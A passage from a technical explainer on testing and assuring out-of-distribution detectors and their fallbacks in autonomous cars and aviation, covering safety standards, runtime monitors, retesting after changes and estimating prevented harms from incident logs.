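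Weighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee if only the frequencies of the inputs have changed and the developer knows by how much. Nobody has that information about a fault they didn't foresee. Adaptive methods, such as the one Lin and colleagues used, don't need exchangeability, but they control only the long-run average of errors.

Even a valid guarantee on alarms covers only d, not s or q.

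### What safety guidance asks for

Developers of safety-critical systems usually write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use. Hodge and colleagues warn against using detection metrics as a guarantee in a safety case. They found that some researchers use an OOD detector's recall or accuracy to judge how safely the system will operate, and treat "OOD" as if it meant "unsafe". They add that even a system that works 99% of the time can cause serious hazards.

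They do recommend measurable requirements for a detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given recall. These are useful targets during development, but they don't replace results from the whole pipeline.

For cars, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides a general framework for the argument. It covers unreasonable risk from functions that perform too poorly, such as a detector that overlooks a flooded road, or are badly specified, such as a fallback with no rule for a person under the car. ISO is preparing a second edition, which was a working draft on July 3, 2026.

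ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals mainly with machine learning. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a traffic-sign detector. Developers have to report any part of the input space in which the AI system doesn't meet its safety requirements, so that the rest of the vehicle can compensate. They also have to set requirements for keeping the system safe in operation, and argue that their chosen safety measures are effective. Such an argument would need evidence about both the out-of-distribution detector and its fallback.

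In Hawkins's example, a check can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the model, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. The model must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. In more than 99% of frames, it must also not report a sign that isn't there, because a needless stop increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

A model could meet the 95% per-frame target by finding 19 of 20 signs in every frame and missing the twentieth every time, so the car might drive past it. Hawkins therefore starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. A false report in 1% of frames means one every 10 seconds on average at 10 frames per second. The car can't brake for each of them, so it has to wait until the model reports a sign in several frames. At 20 metres per second, comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 67 of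 the 80 metres, which leaves about 0.7 seconds, or 6 to 7 frames, to decide whether to brake.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, propose setting a monitor's levels from a safety analysis. They add haze and blur to images of road signs, in varying combinations and strengths, and measure the model's accuracy on each set. They label each set with an operating state and train the monitor to predict that state from an image. In one illustration, accuracy above 90% allows normal operation and accuracy below 20% calls for an emergency stop. This ties each alarm to a response. However, all misread signs count equally toward accuracy, so the developer still has to test how much harm the responses prevent.

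Aviation guidance is still developing. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2), and includes objectives for AI safety risk mitigation. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened to comments for 10 weeks, adds reinforcement learning and explores Level 3. EASA (2026) still called it "proposed" in a September conference paper.

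EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in notice NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of a rulemaking task. A developer can plan tests around these documents, but the requirements may still change.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

The table shows which tests a developer has to repeat after four common changes.

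| Change | What to measure again | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The hazards without the pipeline, the alarms, and the outcomes of the whole pipeline | Physical tests of the fallback, such as braking distances |
| New threshold | Alarm times and false alarms, then the outcomes of the whole pipeline | Stored detector scores and runs without the pipeline |
| New fallback | Outcomes after correct and needless alarms | Detector scores up to the first alarm, and runs without the pipeline |
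| New operating area | The mix of events, the rates of hazards and needless alarms, and the fallback on the new roads | Results for events that are the same in both areas |

Retraining requires the most work because it can leave hazards that the old monitor is bad at catching, as Terrosi and colleagues found.

A developer who lowers the detector's threshold has to test the fallback again, because the car may now stop in different places, such as on a level crossing. The lower threshold is therefore not necessarily safer, even though it never makes a car's first alarm come later.

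A new fallback can also change how the car drives before an alarm. If the planner slows the car to keep an escape route available, the stored runs no longer match how it drives, and the developer has to repeat those too.

Moving a system to a new area can change almost all of its operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and then imported to the UK, where it encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts. If a lasting shift makes retraining necessary, they recommend returning to the system's specification and updating the operational design domain and the safety case along with the model. The same applies if the detector keeps learning after approval, because it is no longer the detector the developer tested.

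New hardware requires timing tests, since a slower computer increases the detection delay. Hodge and colleagues found that few detector papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case, which matters most for a fallback with a deadline.

### Learning from incident logs

Data from deployment can correct the assumptions behind a test, but when an alarm is followed by a safe outcome, engineers can't tell directly from the log whether the alarm prevented harm.

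A developer can estimate how many harms the pipeline prevented by taking a random sample of the alarms that ended safely and reconstructing them in a simulator with the fallback switched off. Suppose a fleet records 500 alarms, of which 490 end safely and 10 end in harm, and another 5 harms without an alarm. The developer reconstructs 100 of the 490 safe events, and 20 of them end in harm. This suggests that the pipeline prevented about 98 harms (20% of 490). If the 10 harms that followed an alarm would also have happened without the fallback, there were 98 + 10 + 5 = 113 hazardous runs, and hazard coverage was 98/113, or 87%.

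With a sample of 100, the range is about 81% to 90%, before allowing for errors in the simulator. Investigators also have to check whether the fallback caused any of the 10 harms, because any it caused would count towards q instead.

Logs can also improve the estimate of the event mix, but counting alarms alone biases it. Suppose a detector flags 95% of fog events and 40% of unfamiliar objects. If the log contains 95 fog alarms and 40 object alarms, the apparent mix is about 70/30. Dividing each count by the detector's recall for that kind of event gives 100 events of each kind. For pipeline G, this correction raises the expected residual harm from 7.4% to 11%. The correction can't recover kinds of event that the detector never flags, so developers should also review a random sample of inputs that raised no alarm.

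A developer can update the harm rate by combining the test results with the service record. Suppose there were 2 harms in 100,000 test runs and 14 in the first 400,000 runs in service. Together, that is 16 in 500,000, or 3.2 per 100,000. This assumes a test run is as informative as a real one. If the developer gives each test run a tenth of the weight, the estimate rises to about 3.5. After a change to the pipeline, the developer should also give the old record less weight and keep the results for each version separate.
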